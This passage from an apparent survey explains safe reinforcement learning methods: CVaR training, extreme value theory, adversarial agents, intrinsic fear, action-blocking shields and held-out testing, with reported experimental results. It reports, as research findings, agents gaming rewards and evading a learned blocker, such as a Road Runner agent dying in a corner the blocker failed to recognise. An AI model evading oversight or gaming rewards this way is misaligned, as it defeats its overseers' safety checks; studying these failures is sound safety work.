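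The two-route grid shows why an agent can get stuck in this way. If it never takes the long route, its average over the worst 5% of episodes is 26. If it takes the long route in 5% of episodes, that average falls to about 19, because the long-route episodes replace safe crossings in the tail and barely reduce the number of collapses. The average rises only as the long route becomes more common, eventually reaching 38. An agent that rarely takes the long route therefore learns to take it less often, even with a perfect gradient. Mead and colleagues warn similarly about starting from a risk-neutral policy when the best cautious policy is very different.

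The sampler's benefit is harder to explain, because exact importance weights would cancel its effect on the agent's preferences. It probably helps by making the gradient less noisy. It may also help because Greenberg and colleagues limited the weights to between 1/5 and 5, which leaves some of the oversampling uncorrected. These limits could cause problems with much rarer events. If a sampler made half the bridges on the two-route grid rotten, the lower limit would raise the weight of a collapse from 0.002 to 0.2. Even a risk-neutral agent would then greatly overestimate the danger and take the detour.

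In the Driving Game, agents trained for 500 steps with $\alpha$ set to 1%. CeSoR's average cost in the worst 1% of episodes was 28% lower than the other agents'. It stayed farther from the erratic lead car, used the accelerator and brake less, and avoided the rare crashes that the risk-neutral agent had. The standard CVaR agent did worse than the risk-neutral agent even on CVaR.

The simulated computing service, which has rare surges of requests, was harder for the sampler. In each hour-long episode, the agent can add or remove one server every minute, but a new server takes two minutes to start. With $\alpha$ at 1% and 100 training steps, CeSoR's tail cost was 44% lower than the risk-neutral agent's and 17% lower than the standard CVaR agent's. CeSoR's average cost was 7% higher than the risk-neutral agent's and 33% lower than the standard CVaR agent's. The standard CVaR agent always ran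 eight servers, while CeSoR usually ran five and added more during a surge.

CeSoR needs a simulator whose contexts the experimenter can control, and a suitable family of distributions for the sampler. In the computing service, the sampler could not make one surge likely without also producing episodes with several surges, and it failed when it learned from the worst 30% of episodes instead of the worst 20%. The confidence intervals that Greenberg and colleagues plot reflect variation between episodes, not between training runs, so they give little evidence of how reliably CeSoR succeeds under repeated training.

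### Methods that keep every episode

Return Capping keeps every episode but counts any return above a cap as equal to the cap. It doesn't require control over contexts. Mead and colleagues, who introduced the method, prove that if the cap equals the value at risk of the best CVaR policy, maximizing the average capped return also maximizes CVaR.

On the two-route grid with $\alpha$ at 5%, the right cap is 38. A safe crossing then counts as 38 instead of 46, so the short route averages

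$$0.999 \times 38 + 0.001 \times (-954) \approx 37.0,$$

and the long route, at 38, becomes the better choice. The agent still has to see a collapse, however. In a batch without one, both routes score 38.

The right cap is usually unknown, so the algorithm estimates it from recent batches and keeps it above a chosen minimum. In Mead and colleagues' version of the Guarded Maze, all six Return Capping runs found the long path. A stronger CVaR baseline built on PPO found it in two runs, took the short path in one and never reached the goal in three. The Return Capping result depended heavily on the minimum cap. When the minimum was high, agents settled on the short path, but when it was low, they stayed indifferent to path length long enough to discover the long path.

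Luo and Delage instead add a second gradient that raises the individual quantiles of the worst returns. Raising these quantiles also raises CVaR, which is their average, and the agent can learn them from every step of every episode. On a maze with batches of only twenty episodes and $\alpha$ at 10%, the standard CVaR gradient failed, and Return Capping found the cautious path in only some of ten runs. Luo and Delage's method settled on that path quickly, though they have not proved that the quantile updates converge from an arbitrary starting point. *CVaR Deep Optimal Stopping* (2026) still uses gradual tightening, combined with a soft penalty, to overcome blindness to success in problems where an agent must decide when to stop.

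### Extreme value theory for very thin tails

Some tails cover such a small fraction of outcomes that a batch contains no useful data about them. For example, the worst 0.1% of 400 episodes is less than one episode. *Extreme value theory* uses moderately bad outcomes to estimate much worse ones. The calculation uses costs, so worse outcomes have larger values.

The first step is to choose a threshold $u$ and record by how much each cost above $u$ exceeds it. For a wide range of distributions, these excesses approximately follow a *generalized Pareto distribution* when $u$ is high enough. The probability of an excess greater than $y$ is then

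$$\left(1+\frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi},$$

where $\sigma$ sets the scale and $\xi$ the shape. A larger $\xi$ means a heavier tail, and $\xi = 0$ gives an exponential distribution. After fitting both numbers to the excesses, the researcher can extrapolate. If $p_u$ is the share of costs above $u$ and $s = p_u/\alpha$, then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha \approx u + \frac{\sigma}{1-\xi}\left(1+\frac{s^{\xi}-1}{\xi}\right),$$

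or $u + \sigma(1+\ln s)$ when $\xi = 0$. The formula requires $\xi$ to be below 1, because otherwise the average excess is infinite.

We can check the formula against the tolls in the Guarded Maze. They occur in 20% of episodes on the short path and are exponentially distributed with a mean of 32, so $u = 0$, $p_u = 0.2$, $\sigma = 32$ and $\xi = 0$. For the worst 5%, the formula gives $32(1+\ln 4) \approx 76$, which matches the earlier calculation. For the worst 0.1%, it gives about 202, even though a batch of 400 would rarely contain enough such tolls to average. The estimate depends strongly on the shape parameter $\xi$. With $\xi = 0.4$ and the same mean excess of 32, the estimate for the worst 0.1% rises to about 618.

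*Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients* (Davar, Godin and Garrido, 2024) builds this estimate into a learning algorithm called POTPG (peaks-over-threshold policy gradient). A low threshold includes ordinary costs that don't follow the Pareto shape, and a high one leaves few excesses to fit, so POTPG tries twenty thresholds, from the 79th to the 98th percentile, and applies a goodness-of-fit test at each. If no fit is satisfactory, it uses the plain average of the worst costs in the sample. To find the gradient, it changes each policy parameter slightly and estimates the CVaR again, which is practical only for policies with few parameters.

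Davar and colleagues first tested POTPG on a problem with a known answer. The policy was a single number $\theta$, and the costs followed a generalized Pareto distribution with scale $(\theta-0.4)^2+2$, so the best policy was $\theta = 0.4$. The goal was to minimize the worst 0.2% of costs, which is only four observations in a sample of 2,000. Over 50 runs, POTPG's error in $\theta$ fell faster than that of the plain average, and its advantage was largest when the tails were heaviest. The test favored POTPG because the costs had exactly the shape it assumes.

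Davar and colleagues then considered a bank that has sold a call option, which gives the buyer the right to buy a stock at a fixed price. The bank loses heavily if the stock price jumps, and it can offset part of this risk by buying other, expensive options. The policy was the fraction of the risk to offset. They simulated a million outcomes for each of several fractions and found that offsetting about 60% minimized the average loss in the worst 0.1% of cases. POTPG came much closer to that figure than the plain average did, and its advantage was larger with 1,000 simulated price paths per step than with 10,000. Neither method converged to it exactly, because both estimates are biased in finite samples.

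In October 2026, Pérez Mendoza and Godin extended the approach to neural networks by differentiating the CVaR formula directly, so that one calculation gives the gradient for every parameter. On a test problem with its optimum at (2, −1), their method started at (4, −3) and reached (1.99, −0.99) after 100 steps. Optimizing the plain average followed a similar path, so this test shows that the new gradient works but not that it is better.

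Their main experiment also used a sold option, on a stock whose price jumps in about 2.5% of episodes. Both methods trained a network to minimize the worst 0.1% of losses. On 100,000 ordinary test paths, the two networks had the same average loss, −1.31 (a small gain). On 3,000 paths with the most extreme 0.1% of option payoffs, the network trained with extreme value theory lost 10.03 on average, compared with 17.49 for the other. This advantage persisted when the researchers reduced the training data from 400,000 paths to 50,000. However, both networks reached a similar CVaR on validation data during training, and Pérez Mendoza and Godin caution that the gain on extreme paths doesn't imply an equal reduction in overall risk.

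### Training against an adversary

CVaR also has an interpretation in terms of an opponent. Greenberg and colleagues mention this equivalence, which they attribute to 2015 work by Chow and others. Suppose an adversary can change the probabilities of outcomes but cannot multiply any of them by more than $1/\alpha$. If $P$ is the true distribution and $Q$ the adversary's, then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \min_{Q\,\le\,P/\alpha}\mathbb{E}_Q[R].$$

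With $\alpha$ at 5%, the adversary can make any outcome up to twenty times as likely. On the two-route grid, it raises the chance of a collapse from 0.001 to 0.02, so the average penalty on the short route becomes 20, which equals the CVaR calculated earlier. An agent that does well against this adversary is therefore a CVaR agent.

Adversaries in practice are usually less restricted. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017), a second learning agent applies forces to a simulated robot to make the first agent fail. The method treats simulator errors as extra forces, so an agent that withstands the adversary should also cope with a world that differs from the simulator. *Falsification-Based Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2020) replaces the adversary's reward function with formal safety specifications, so there are fewer reward functions to design. *Improved Robustness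 and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019) argues that ordinary driving simulation produces too few dangerous episodes to train on, but also describes a trade-off between efficiency and robustness.

*Risk Averse Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Seita and colleagues, 2019) added a measure of risk to adversarial training and tested it in TORCS, a car-racing simulator. The agent and the adversary took turns controlling the same car, with the adversary choosing one action after every ten of the agent's. Each used ten networks to estimate the value of every action and treated disagreement among them as risk, which the agent tended to avoid and the adversary tended to seek. The agent lost 2.5 points for a crash, far more than it could earn in one step.

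The table gives the average crash penalty per episode, measured when each agent performed best. DQN is a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action.

| Training | No interference | Random actions in the test | Adversary in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | −0.80 | −3.0 | −4.0 |
| Adversary only | −0.30 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Random actions and risk term | −0.09 | −0.4 | −2.0 |
| Adversary and risk term | −0.08 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

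The combination did best in every column, but agents that had trained against an adversary had an advantage in the last one. The lower penalties with random interference are therefore better evidence of general robustness.

CVaR measures how bad an action's worst outcomes are, while the risk term uses disagreement between networks to measure uncertainty about the action's average value. On the two-route grid, ten networks with enough data would all estimate the short route's average value as 45, so the risk term would be zero and the agent would take that route.

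An adversary can also prevent the agent from learning. When Pan and colleagues introduced an adversary at the start of training, the agent earned no reward, so they let the agent train alone for 550,000 steps before adding one. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) describes a related problem in which the adversary learns faster than the agent and creates disturbances that are too aggressive. That paper limits the adversary through the training objective.

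### Too much caution

Training on the worst outcomes can produce an agent that does almost nothing. Mead and colleagues tested a betting game in which the agent starts with 16 tokens and makes six bets, each with a 0.8 probability of winning. With $\alpha$ at 20%, an agent trained with the standard CVaR gradient learned to bet nothing. They also trained an agent for CVaR to land a simulated spacecraft. It chose the safe side of the landing pad but remained too cautious to improve further. A different algorithm, Return Capping, found policies with a higher CVaR in both tasks, so the problem was the learning algorithm rather than the objective.

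Training for the worst outcomes can also produce more caution than a disaster warrants. Over 1,000 episodes on the two-route grid, always taking the detour gives up 8,000 points to prevent an average of one loss of 1,000. If the penalty measures the harm correctly and good episodes can compensate for bad ones, the short route is the sensible choice. The detour is easier to justify when one collapse would end the whole operation, or when the person harmed gains nothing from the other 999 crossings.

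Any particular $\alpha$ is arguably arbitrary, but on the two-route grid the exact value hardly matters because every level below 12.5% favors the detour. A researcher can show this by reporting results at several levels. Using an adversary or a reshaped reward to make an agent cautious also requires a choice, and according to Mead and colleagues, it is hard to say how cautious the agent becomes, whereas $\alpha$ has a plain meaning. Changing $\alpha$ later may require new training. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) gives an example in which no single policy of a common type is best for levels of 25%, 50% and 75%, even though the policy adjusts its actions to a running risk level.

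### Where extrapolation and dynamic programming go wrong

Extreme value theory assumes that the worst losses continue the pattern of milder ones. This is reasonable in the Guarded Maze, where a toll of 200 is a larger version of a toll of 50. The assumption fails on the two-route grid, where four hundred safe crossings all take the same four steps and give no evidence of a penalty of 1,000. Similarly, a driver's record of slightly late braking may be little help in predicting an accident with a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van.

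The goodness-of-fit test offers only limited protection. Pérez Mendoza and Godin stress that passing it doesn't prove that the tail has the assumed shape. The test also can't account for kinds of disaster missing from the data. When it rejects every threshold, the algorithm goes back to averaging the few worst observations, which was the original problem.

CVaR also causes errors in dynamic programming. Averages can be computed step by step, but the worst 5% of whole episodes need not consist of the worst 5% of outcomes at each step. One well-known method, published by Chow and others in 2015, tries to handle this by tracking a risk level along with the state. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that this method can still choose the wrong policy. In one example, it selects an action whose CVaR it calculates as 100 when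 the true value is 0.

The policy gradients described above avoid this error because they calculate CVaR from the returns of complete episodes. They have a related limitation, since the best action for CVaR can depend on how much reward the agent has already collected. Mead and colleagues handle this by adding the agent's running total to the state. With any method, a researcher can catch an inflated value by running the trained policy many times and calculating its CVaR from the full returns.

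## Train the agent to avoid or block dangerous actions

An agent that has learned to take the detour on the two-route grid no longer crosses the bridge, so it sees no more collapses. If it uses a neural network and keeps learning, it may forget the danger and return to the short route.

### Why agents forget dangers

DQN trains on a replay buffer of past experience. As the agent improves, its early disasters drop out of the buffer, and further training can change the network's predictions for dangerous states. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, point out that a larger penalty does not solve this, because the penalty leaves the buffer along with the episode. Keeping every episode only postpones the problem, since disasters become a shrinking share of the data.

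Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) measured this forgetting in Pong in *Trial without Error*. They defined a catastrophe as the agent moving its paddle near the bottom of the screen, and a second program blocked and recorded each attempt. The table shows the number of attempts per episode in long runs.

| How the agent chose its moves | Still learning | Learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| At random, using its policy's probabilities | 0.012 | 0.003 |
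| Always the most probable move | 0.079 | 0 |

Removing the randomness did not help while the agent was still learning, so forgetting is a better explanation than bad luck. Even after the agent had mastered the game, its probability of making a catastrophic move varied between one in a billion and three in ten. Freezing the policy stops the forgetting, but the experimenter might freeze it during a lapse, and a frozen agent can't adapt.

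### Adventure Seeker and intrinsic fear

Lipton and colleagues built *Adventure Seeker* to show the problem in a very simple setting. The agent stands on a hill that slopes up to the right, at a position $s$ between 0 and 1. It starts each episode between 0.25 and 0.75. On each turn the agent steps 0.01 left or right, and the environment adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The reward equals $s$, so it increases as the agent climbs, but passing either end of the hill is a catastrophe and ends the episode.

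A good policy moves right until it reaches some threshold, then turns back. An agent that steps left from 0.95 falls off the edge about once in a billion tries, while one that waits until 0.99 falls about 2% of the time. DQN quickly learned to avoid the edge, but after further training it always moved right.

Their remedy, *intrinsic fear*, trains a second network to recognise danger:

1. After each catastrophe, store the last few states before it in a danger buffer. The number of states is the fear radius.
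2. Store the other states in a safe buffer.
3. Train a classifier $F(s)$, with outputs from 0 to 1, on equal numbers of examples from both buffers.
4. Subtract the classifier's output for the next state $s'$, multiplied by a fear factor $\lambda$, from the target that DQN learns towards.

Without discounting, the new target for a step that doesn't end the episode is

$$y = r + \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - \lambda F(s'),$$

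where $Q(s',a')$ is the estimated value of action $a'$ in the next state. The danger buffer keeps its contents, so half of the classifier's training examples remain dangerous however rare catastrophes become.

In Adventure Seeker, with a radius of 5 and a fear factor of 40, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 episodes. In Cart-Pole, where the agent pushes a cart left and right to balance a pole on it, an ordinary DQN settled into a constant rate of failure. Intrinsic fear did far better, but a radius of 5 gave unreliable results because five steps before a failure the agent could no longer save the pole, so Lipton and colleagues raised the radius to 20. Replaying catastrophes to DQN more often did not help.

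They then counted each lost life as a catastrophe in three Atari games. Intrinsic fear raised the reward in all three. It also reduced catastrophes in Asteroids, but not in Seaquest, where they suspect the agent got more reward by trading lives for points. In Freeway, DQN never scored within the time limit, while the agent with intrinsic fear learned to cross the road.

The penalty could make an agent too cautious, so Lipton and colleagues bounded how much reward the agent could lose as a result. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the best policy spends at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its time in danger states. The penalty lowers that policy's score by at most $\lambda\varepsilon$ per step, where $\lambda$ is the fear factor. The policy that is optimal under the penalty scores at least as well, and removing the penalty can only raise its score, so it earns at most $\lambda\varepsilon$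 less per step than the best policy. With a fear factor of 40, the bound reaches 1, the largest possible loss, when $\varepsilon$ is 2.5%, so it guarantees nothing at or above that value. It also does not limit the number of catastrophes.

The two-route grid violates the assumption, because the best risk-neutral policy passes through dangerous states in every episode. If an agent always takes the short route and the fear radius is 2, the danger buffer holds only the two cells before the bridge, while the safe buffer holds the whole route. The classifier then gives the cell beside the bridge a danger of about 0.7, although the true chance of a collapse is 0.001, because its training oversamples the danger buffer without importance weights. With a fear factor above about 10, even a risk-neutral agent would take the detour.

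### Why a limit on average cost is too weak

The constrained MDPs described earlier limit average cost instead of adding a penalty, but an agent can stay within that limit and still cause a rare disaster. *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* (Lin, Moothedath and Borkar, 2026) notes that a car has to keep a safe distance at all times, not just on average.

*Quantile Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) limits the probability that an episode's cost $C$ exceeds a threshold $\ell$. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) describes both this constraint and a stricter one on CVaR, the average cost of the worst episodes. If the worst 5% of episodes cost less than $\ell$ on average, no more than 5% of episodes can cost more than $\ell$. The reverse does not hold, and the short route is a counterexample when $\ell$ is 10 and only collapses count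 as a cost.

| Constraint | Value on the short route | Route allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost at most 10 | 1 | Yes |
| Cost above 10 in at most 5% of episodes | 0.1% | Yes |
| Average cost of the worst 5% at most 10 | 20 | No |

A limit on probability therefore rules out a 1-in-1,000 disaster only if the designer sets the limit below 1 in 1,000. All three constraints apply to a policy as a whole, so an agent can still cause disasters while it learns to satisfy them.

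### What a shield needs

A shield checks individual actions. In each state $s$, it marks every action $a$ as allowed, $S(s,a)=1$, or blocked, $S(s,a)=0$. The agent then chooses among the allowed actions in their original proportions:

$$\pi_S(a\mid s) = \frac{\pi(a\mid s)\,S(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s)\,S(s,a')}.$$

If the shield blocks every action, the denominator is zero and the agent needs a fallback. The main designs differ in how they handle this case and in the information they require.

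| Source of the shield | What it needs | When protection starts | If no action passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human intervention | A person who can see the danger coming | Immediately, while the person watches | Allow the action with the lowest danger score |
| Table of past mistakes | A label for each catastrophic action | After the first mistake of each type | Follow a default policy |
| Probabilistic model | Unsafe states, possible transitions and data | Once someone has computed the shield | Allow the safest action and others close to it |

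### Learning from human intervention

Saunders and colleagues had a person watch a new agent play a slowed-down game for about four and a half hours. The person blocked catastrophic actions, and the agent received a penalty for each attempt. The researchers then trained a network to imitate the person, and the network supervised the agent for another 12 to 24 hours. It blocked any action whose danger score exceeded a threshold. An experimenter can start with a very low threshold, which blocks many safe actions, and raise it until the agent can learn the game.

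Without supervision, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each of three games. Supervised agents caused none in Pong or in Space Invaders, where a catastrophe meant shooting one's own barriers. In Road Runner, where a catastrophe meant dying on the first level, supervision reduced the death rate from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame. Agents that received large penalties but were not blocked kept causing catastrophes in all three games.

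Road Runner was harder partly because dying at the right moment lets the agent replay an easy part of the game for more points. When a catastrophe increases reward, a learning agent will tend to find cases its blocker misses. An early version of the blocker prevented the usual way of dying for points, but after 16 million frames the agent discovered that it could wait to be killed in the top right corner, where the blocker failed to recognise the danger. The researchers spent twenty minutes correcting labels in the training data, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

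Rarity makes the human's job much longer. The time required is the seconds per observation, multiplied by the number of observations per catastrophe and the number of catastrophes needed. In Pong this came to

$$0.8 \times 166 \times 120 \approx 16{,}000 \text{ seconds},$$

or about 4.4 hours. An agent that had already learned to avoid the danger would attempt a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 observations, and the same job would take 110 days. On the two-route grid, suppose the person can see the rot and needs 120 examples at four observations per episode. Collecting them would take about 107 hours at the true frequency, but only 13 minutes if the simulator made half the bridges rotten.

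*Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (Prakash, Khatwani et al., 2019) reduced the human's involvement to 1,000 steps. The agent first learned to predict the results of its actions and used the predictions to plan. An ordinary policy-gradient agent then began its training with the first agent's successful episodes. The table shows total catastrophes during training on a four-by-four grid with fire and on island navigation.

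| Agent | Grid with fire | Island navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | 162 | 188 |
| Policy gradient with blocker | 54 | 157 |
| Planning first | 49 | 100 |
| Planning first, with blocker | 7 | 22 |

In a separate test on island navigation, the blocker trained on the planning agent's data caught every dangerous action in the test examples. The agent still entered the water 22 times, probably because it met situations those examples didn't cover.

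The blocker's false alarms matter more when dangers are rare. It classified 89% of the test examples correctly, and 19% of its blocks were mistaken. Those figures imply that nearly half the examples were dangerous and that it blocked about one safe action in five. If only one proposed action in 1,000 were dangerous, it would block about 200 safe actions for every dangerous one. Doubling the human's share to 2,000 steps eliminated false alarms on the test examples. Kenton and colleagues trained a similar blocking classifier for use on unseen maps.

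### Remembering every mistake

*Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2022) introduces ShieldPPO, a version of PPO that learns which actions to block. Whenever an action proves catastrophic, ShieldPPO stores the state and action in a table and never lets the agent take that action in that state again.

*LavaGrid* is a test environment in which about 94% of episodes contain no lava. The agent earns 10 points for reaching the goal and loses 1,000 for stepping into lava, which also ends the episode. It receives only a code for the grid's current arrangement and can't see the lava, so it can't apply what it learns about one arrangement to another.

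In the single-agent test, which averaged five runs, only ShieldPPO consistently found the best policy. CPO, a constrained method, converged to a slightly worse one. WCSAC, which trains for CVaR, almost never moved, and in most runs ordinary PPO didn't either. Shperberg and colleagues suspect that PPO repeated serious mistakes until it learned that moving was bad. When ten agents shared one table, they found the best policy about ten times faster than with separate tables.

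The table stops the agent from repeating a mistake, but LavaGrid has about $2\times10^{25}$ possible lava arrangements, so nearly all of the agent's mistakes could be new. On the two-route grid, the table would also ban the bridge permanently after a single collapse, because the agent can't tell a rotten bridge from a sound one. A designer who wants the agent to take the detour would accept that ban, but a risk-neutral designer would consider 999 out of 1,000 blocks false alarms.

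### Shields computed from a model

Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, compute a shield from a fixed dataset, before the agent acts. They assume knowledge of the unsafe states and of which transitions are possible, but estimate the probabilities. If the data include $N$ uses of an action, they place a margin of

$$\eta = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}$$

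on either side of each estimate, where $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the true value lies outside. They then assume the worst probabilities within these ranges. The shield blocks an action if the chance of failing to reach the goal safely could exceed a threshold $\theta$.

This design handles missing data well. If the dataset has no crossings, the shield blocks the bridge because a collapse is possible. If $\delta$ is 0.1 and the observed collapse rate matches the true rate of 0.001, the shield would allow the bridge after about 38 crossings with $\theta = 0.2$, and after about 18,500 with $\theta = 0.01$. Galesloot and colleagues used 0.2 in three of their four environments, so those shields would soon permit an action with a 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster.

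Three of the environments were randomly generated MDPs with five traps, an eight-by-eight Frozen Lake, and Wet Chicken, where a boat earns more the closer it drifts to a waterfall. The fourth was a small Pacman maze, with $\theta$ at 0.01. The researchers ran each experiment 1,000 times and reported the overall average and the 1% CVaR, which is the average of the worst ten runs. Each run's score is an average return, so this CVaR measures the harm from an unlucky dataset, not an unlucky episode.

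With little data, shielded methods generally did better on both measures. In Pacman, their worst 1% of runs beat the average of the unshielded runs at every dataset size. In Frozen Lake, agents with small datasets stayed out of the holes but failed to reach the goal. The advantage mostly disappeared as the datasets grew.

A shield that blocks unfamiliar actions also stops an online learner from gathering evidence that they are safe. With such a shield, the agent on the two-route grid would never make the 18,500 crossings. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) therefore let 5% of the agent's moves be random and bypass the shield. They recomputed the shield every 1,000 episodes, looking 100 steps ahead and allowing up to a 5% chance of harm. The table gives averages over 100 repetitions.

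| Environment | Task | Reward | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Avoid another plane that changes altitude at random | 14.89 | 8.3% |
| Antlion | Walk round a predator without slipping towards it | 5.27 | 4.5% |
| Sinkholes | Reach goals while avoiding holes | 57.05 | 3.6% |
| Crossroads | Choose between a safe road and a more rewarding, risky one | 5.12 | 0.0% |
| Gravity | Visit checkpoints near a gravity well | 8.27 | 3.9% |

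Without a shield, 40.1% of episodes were unsafe in crossroads and 99.2% in gravity. In gravity, with a shield that knew the true probabilities, only 4.5% of episodes were unsafe and the agent earned a reward of 19.86, so uncertainty about the probabilities reduced the adaptive agent's reward by more than half. The aircraft figure exceeds the 5% limit partly because the shield considers only future risk from each state, so risks can add up over an episode. The shield also seldom found an action that passed in this environment, and usually fell back on the safest ones available.

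### A separate emergency controller

Lin and colleagues split control between a regular controller, which chooses where to go, and an emergency controller, which chooses between a normal mode and a shield mode. The emergency controller learns to keep the agent safe even if the regular controller chooses the worst direction. The probability of staying safe for $n$ steps shrinks roughly like $\Lambda^n$, so the emergency controller tries to make $\Lambda$ as large as possible. If $\Lambda$ reaches 1, the probability doesn't shrink as $n$ grows, but even at $\Lambda = 0.999$ the agent has only about a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps.

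Lin and colleagues used a five-by-five grid with three unsafe cells between the start and the goal. Normal mode moves the agent in the chosen direction 70% of the time. Shield mode does so only 60% of the time, but cancels any move into an unsafe cell. They also simplified Safety-Gymnasium's CarGoal task to 169 safe states and one unsafe state. They trained with 100 random seeds and tested each policy for up to 60 decisions. In both tasks, their policies had zero probability of entering an unsafe state, while two earlier methods, RCRL and RESPO, entered them often and reached the goal less often.

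These tasks provide a mode that is safe by construction, so the experiment shows that the method learns to select that mode. The guarantee doesn't cover exploration or any finite amount of training, and the car task doesn't meet the theorem's assumptions. The algorithm might also fail to avoid rare hazards, because it switches modes only when the estimated improvement exceeds a set margin. If normal mode failed once in 1,000 moves, the two modes' values would differ by about 0.001. If the margin were larger than that, an agent that started in normal mode might never leave it.

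### When the shield acts too late

Saunders and colleagues chose catastrophes that the overseer could prevent at the last moment. They note that losing a point in Pong often can't be prevented this way, because the decisive mistake may have come hundreds of frames earlier. ShieldPPO has the same weakness. Once the agent is in a dead end, banning the final action is useless, so the table has to ban the action that led there. Shperberg and colleagues assume that the agent is told which action that was, perhaps by a simulator run backwards or by experts who investigate the accident.

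A model-based shield looks ahead only as far as its designer allows. In the crossroads environment, the agent commits to a road for 100 steps. With a lookahead of 75 steps or fewer, the agent took the risky road and 40.1% of episodes were unsafe, the same as without a shield. With a lookahead of 100 steps, no episodes were unsafe. In the gravity environment, extending the lookahead from 6 steps to 200 reduced unsafe episodes from 47.1% to 1.5%, but cut the reward from 24.61 to 1.24.

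## Test on layouts the agent has not seen

An agent that avoids every danger on its training maps may only have memorised where the dangers are. Researchers check for this by testing the agent on *held-out layouts*, which come from the same generator as the training layouts but were not used in training. Kenton and colleagues used this kind of test to study catastrophes in 2019.

### The test procedure

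1. Generate a set of layouts and split it into a training set and a held-out set, with no layout in both.
2. Train the agent on the training set only, and check that it performs well there.
3. Switch off learning and random exploration.
4. Run one episode on each held-out layout.
5. Count separately the episodes that end at the goal, in a timeout and in a catastrophe.
6. Repeat with other random seeds and with training sets of different sizes.

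On a small grid, the training and test maps can easily overlap. A 25-cell board without walls has only $25 \times 24 \times 23 = 13{,}800$ arrangements of the agent, the goal and one lava cell. If an experimenter picked 1,000 of them for training and drew the test maps at random without excluding those 1,000, the agent would have trained on about 7% of the test maps.

Exploration can also distort the count. At the end of training, the agents in the 2019 study still made 5% of their moves at random. With four directions to choose from, an agent next to a lava square steps into it by accident 1.25% of the time, which could easily hide a real difference between two methods.

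On a grid without randomness, a second episode on the same layout would add nothing, because a fixed policy would repeat the same moves.

### Lava on unseen maps

The 5×5 lava world came in two versions, both with walls. In Full, the agent saw the whole map. In Reveal, it saw a 3×3 area and uncovered the rest by moving. Kenton and colleagues trained agents on sets of between 1 and 1,000 maps and compared six methods, all based on DQN.

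| Method | How the agent chooses a move |
|---|---|
| Plain DQN | One network, highest estimated value |
| Dropout | The same, but training randomly switches off 20% of the network's units |
| Ensemble | Highest average estimate of nine networks |
| Majority vote | The move that most of the nine networks prefer |
| Blocker | One network, with a classifier that can reject its choice |
| Blocker and ensemble | Average of nine networks, with the same classifier |

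The nine networks started from different random parameters and trained separately. The blocker learned from the agent's training moves, each labeled by whether it had ended in lava. In the test, the blocker rejected any move with a predicted probability of catastrophe above 50%. The agent then proposed its next-best move, and if the blocker rejected all of them, the episode ended.

The plain DQN still walked into lava on some unseen maps, even after performing almost perfectly on 1,000 training maps. In the published plots for Reveal, the axis for catastrophes on unseen maps runs from 0 to 9%, and the axis for solved maps runs from 25% to 75%. The appendix plots all six methods in both versions, with axes that reach 12% for catastrophes and 90% for solved maps. Most of the modified agents had fewer catastrophes than the plain DQN, including those trained on very few maps, but the modifications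 did not eliminate catastrophes.

The blocker made the agent safer, but with more than 100 training maps, an agent with a blocker solved fewer unseen maps than one without, probably because the blocker rejected too many safe moves. OATML, a machine-learning group at Oxford, overlooked this in a later summary of the study, which states that the modifications did not reduce the share of maps solved.

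Agents solved more maps in Full than in Reveal but had catastrophes about equally often, which suggests that missing information was not the main cause of the catastrophes. If the 3×3 view is centred on the agent, it always includes the cell the agent is about to enter, so an agent that stepped into lava could see the lava and misjudged it. The type of network may have contributed. These networks received the map as one long list of pixel values, so their design did not make them treat lava to the left of the agent the same way in every part of the board.

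In one example from the study, an unseen map had lava to the agent's left, and one of the nine networks in the ensemble gave its highest value to moving left. Following that network alone would have killed the agent, but the average of the nine favored a safe move. If each network chose the lava on 3% of maps and their mistakes were independent, at least five of the nine would make that mistake together on only about three maps in a million. The remaining catastrophes suggest that the networks, which had trained on the same maps, often made the same mistakes.

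More training maps would probably have helped. Kenton and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents generalized perfectly on similar grids after training on 10,000 maps, although that work did not measure safety. The number required also depends on how the agent learns. *Latent learning* (2025) trained reinforcement learning agents on 3,072 maps in a different gridworld, and they did much worse on the test when trained on only 100. Agents that learned by imitating an expert generalized better from 100 maps.

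### Jumping into lava

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the original version of CoinRun, a platform game that generates each level from a number called a seed. In that version, the agent starts at the far left and must reach a coin at the far right. Hitting an obstacle kills the agent immediately. Only the coin earns a reward, so dying scores the same as running out of time.

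Kenton and colleagues modified the game and trained ensembles of five PPO agents on 10 to 200 levels. Combining the five agents' choices did not significantly reduce catastrophes on unseen levels.

The suspected reason was that danger is immediate on the grid but often delayed in CoinRun. A jump in CoinRun can take about five steps to land in lava, and the agent cannot change course in mid-air, so it has to recognise the danger from further away.

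The grid's blocker would fail here, as would other shields that act too late, because it learns from the move immediately before the catastrophe. In a bad jump, the agent makes that move in mid-air.

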